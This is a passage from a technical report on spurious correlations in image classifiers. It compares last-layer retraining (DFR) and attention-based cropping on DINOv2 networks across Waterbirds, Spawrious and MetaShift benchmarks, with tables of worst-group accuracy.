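| Both features match the class | 90.25% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 84.1% |
| Only $a$ fails | 4.75% | 84.1% | 99.3% | 84.1% |
| Only $b$ fails | 4.75% | 84.1% | 31.8% | 84.1% |
| Both fail | 0.25% | 2.6% | 31.8% | 84.1% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 2.6% to 31.8%, but accuracy falls by 52 points in the group where only $b$ fails, which is 19 times as large as the group where both $a$ and $b$ fail. Someone who measured only the four groups formed by the class and $a$ would see about 96% accuracy in each and conclude that the refit had worked.

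Delzer and Bender found unknown features of this kind in their data by accident. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped some images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and appeared only in images of healthy tissue. On the hair-colour task, it grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. Balancing the hospitals would not remove the link between the bar and healthy tissue. No selection from those images could, because the bar, like the chest drain, occurs in only one class.

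### Newer image networks

DFR also works with embeddings from recent self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) tested it on DINOv2, a family of vision transformers. They did not train the feature extractors on the benchmarks, so only the last layer learned the task.

Their own method crops each image around the regions that receive the most attention from a small DINOv2 network, then fits an ordinary linear classifier to embeddings of the crops. The cropping removes much of the background before embedding, and the method needs no group labels.

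The benchmarks are Waterbirds, two versions of Spawrious (another image benchmark with misleading backgrounds), and two datasets of animals photographed in various contexts. One of these two, MetaShift Animals, has eight classes and test images showing contexts absent from training. The DINOv2 networks compared range in size from ViT-S, with 21 million weights, to ViT-G, with 1.1 billion. The table gives worst-class accuracy for MetaShift Animals and WGA for the other benchmarks, both in per cent.

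| Network | Last layer | Spawrious O2O | Spawrious M2M | Waterbirds | Cat vs. dog | MetaShift Animals |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-S | ordinary | 71.7 | 25.0 | 72.7 | 56.0 | 63.2 |
| ViT-S | DFR | 74.9 | 49.9 | 90.4 | 54.5 | 72.0 |
| ViT-S | ordinary, on crops | 80.2 | 58.1 | 80.4 | 68.3 | 67.0 |
| ViT-S | DFR, on crops | 88.8 | 64.6 | 91.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-G | ordinary | 77.7 | 52.4 | 92.8 | 76.8 | 75.9 |
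| ViT-G | DFR | 89.9 | 73.9 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 76.6 |

DFR beat an ordinary last layer on four of the five benchmarks with either network, but was two or three points worse on the fifth, cats and dogs. With ViT-G, it gained 12 points on Spawrious O2O and 22 on M2M but less than one on MetaShift Animals. Balancing the contexts in the training data may do little for contexts that the layer has never seen, although this doesn't always hold, since the gain there was nine points with ViT-S.

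Using a larger network can help as much as refitting the last layer. ViT-G with an ordinary last layer scored higher than ViT-S with DFR on all five benchmarks, which matches what Izmailov and colleagues found with BERT and DeBERTa. Refitting was still worthwhile for ViT-G on Spawrious.

Cropping beat DFR on three of the five benchmarks with ViT-S, and combining the two beat DFR alone on all five, including by 13.9 points on Spawrious O2O. The two methods complement each other because DFR can only reduce the weight of background information that has already reached the embedding, while cropping keeps some of it out. Cropping would not help where the core and spurious features are in the same part of the image, as hair colour and gender largely are in CelebA.

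Rammohan and colleagues also found that larger DINOv2 networks direct less of their final attention to the main object. On ImageNet, the share inside the object's bounding box drops from 74.5% for ViT-S to 67.6% for ViT-G. Yet WGA after DFR rose with network size on all five benchmarks. An embedding can evidently include more of the surroundings and still represent the object in a form a linear layer can use.

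Zaazou and Thomas's results for CLIP and SigLIP 2, described earlier, support the same conclusion. They are weaker evidence about new settings because they come from Waterbirds, a standard benchmark.

The text results in the earlier sections come from BERT and DeBERTa, which are much smaller than current large language models. Classifiers built on large language models can also end in a linear layer, and so can reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Someone with a group-balanced set could retrain that layer in the same way, but the BERT and DeBERTa results do not show how much it would help.
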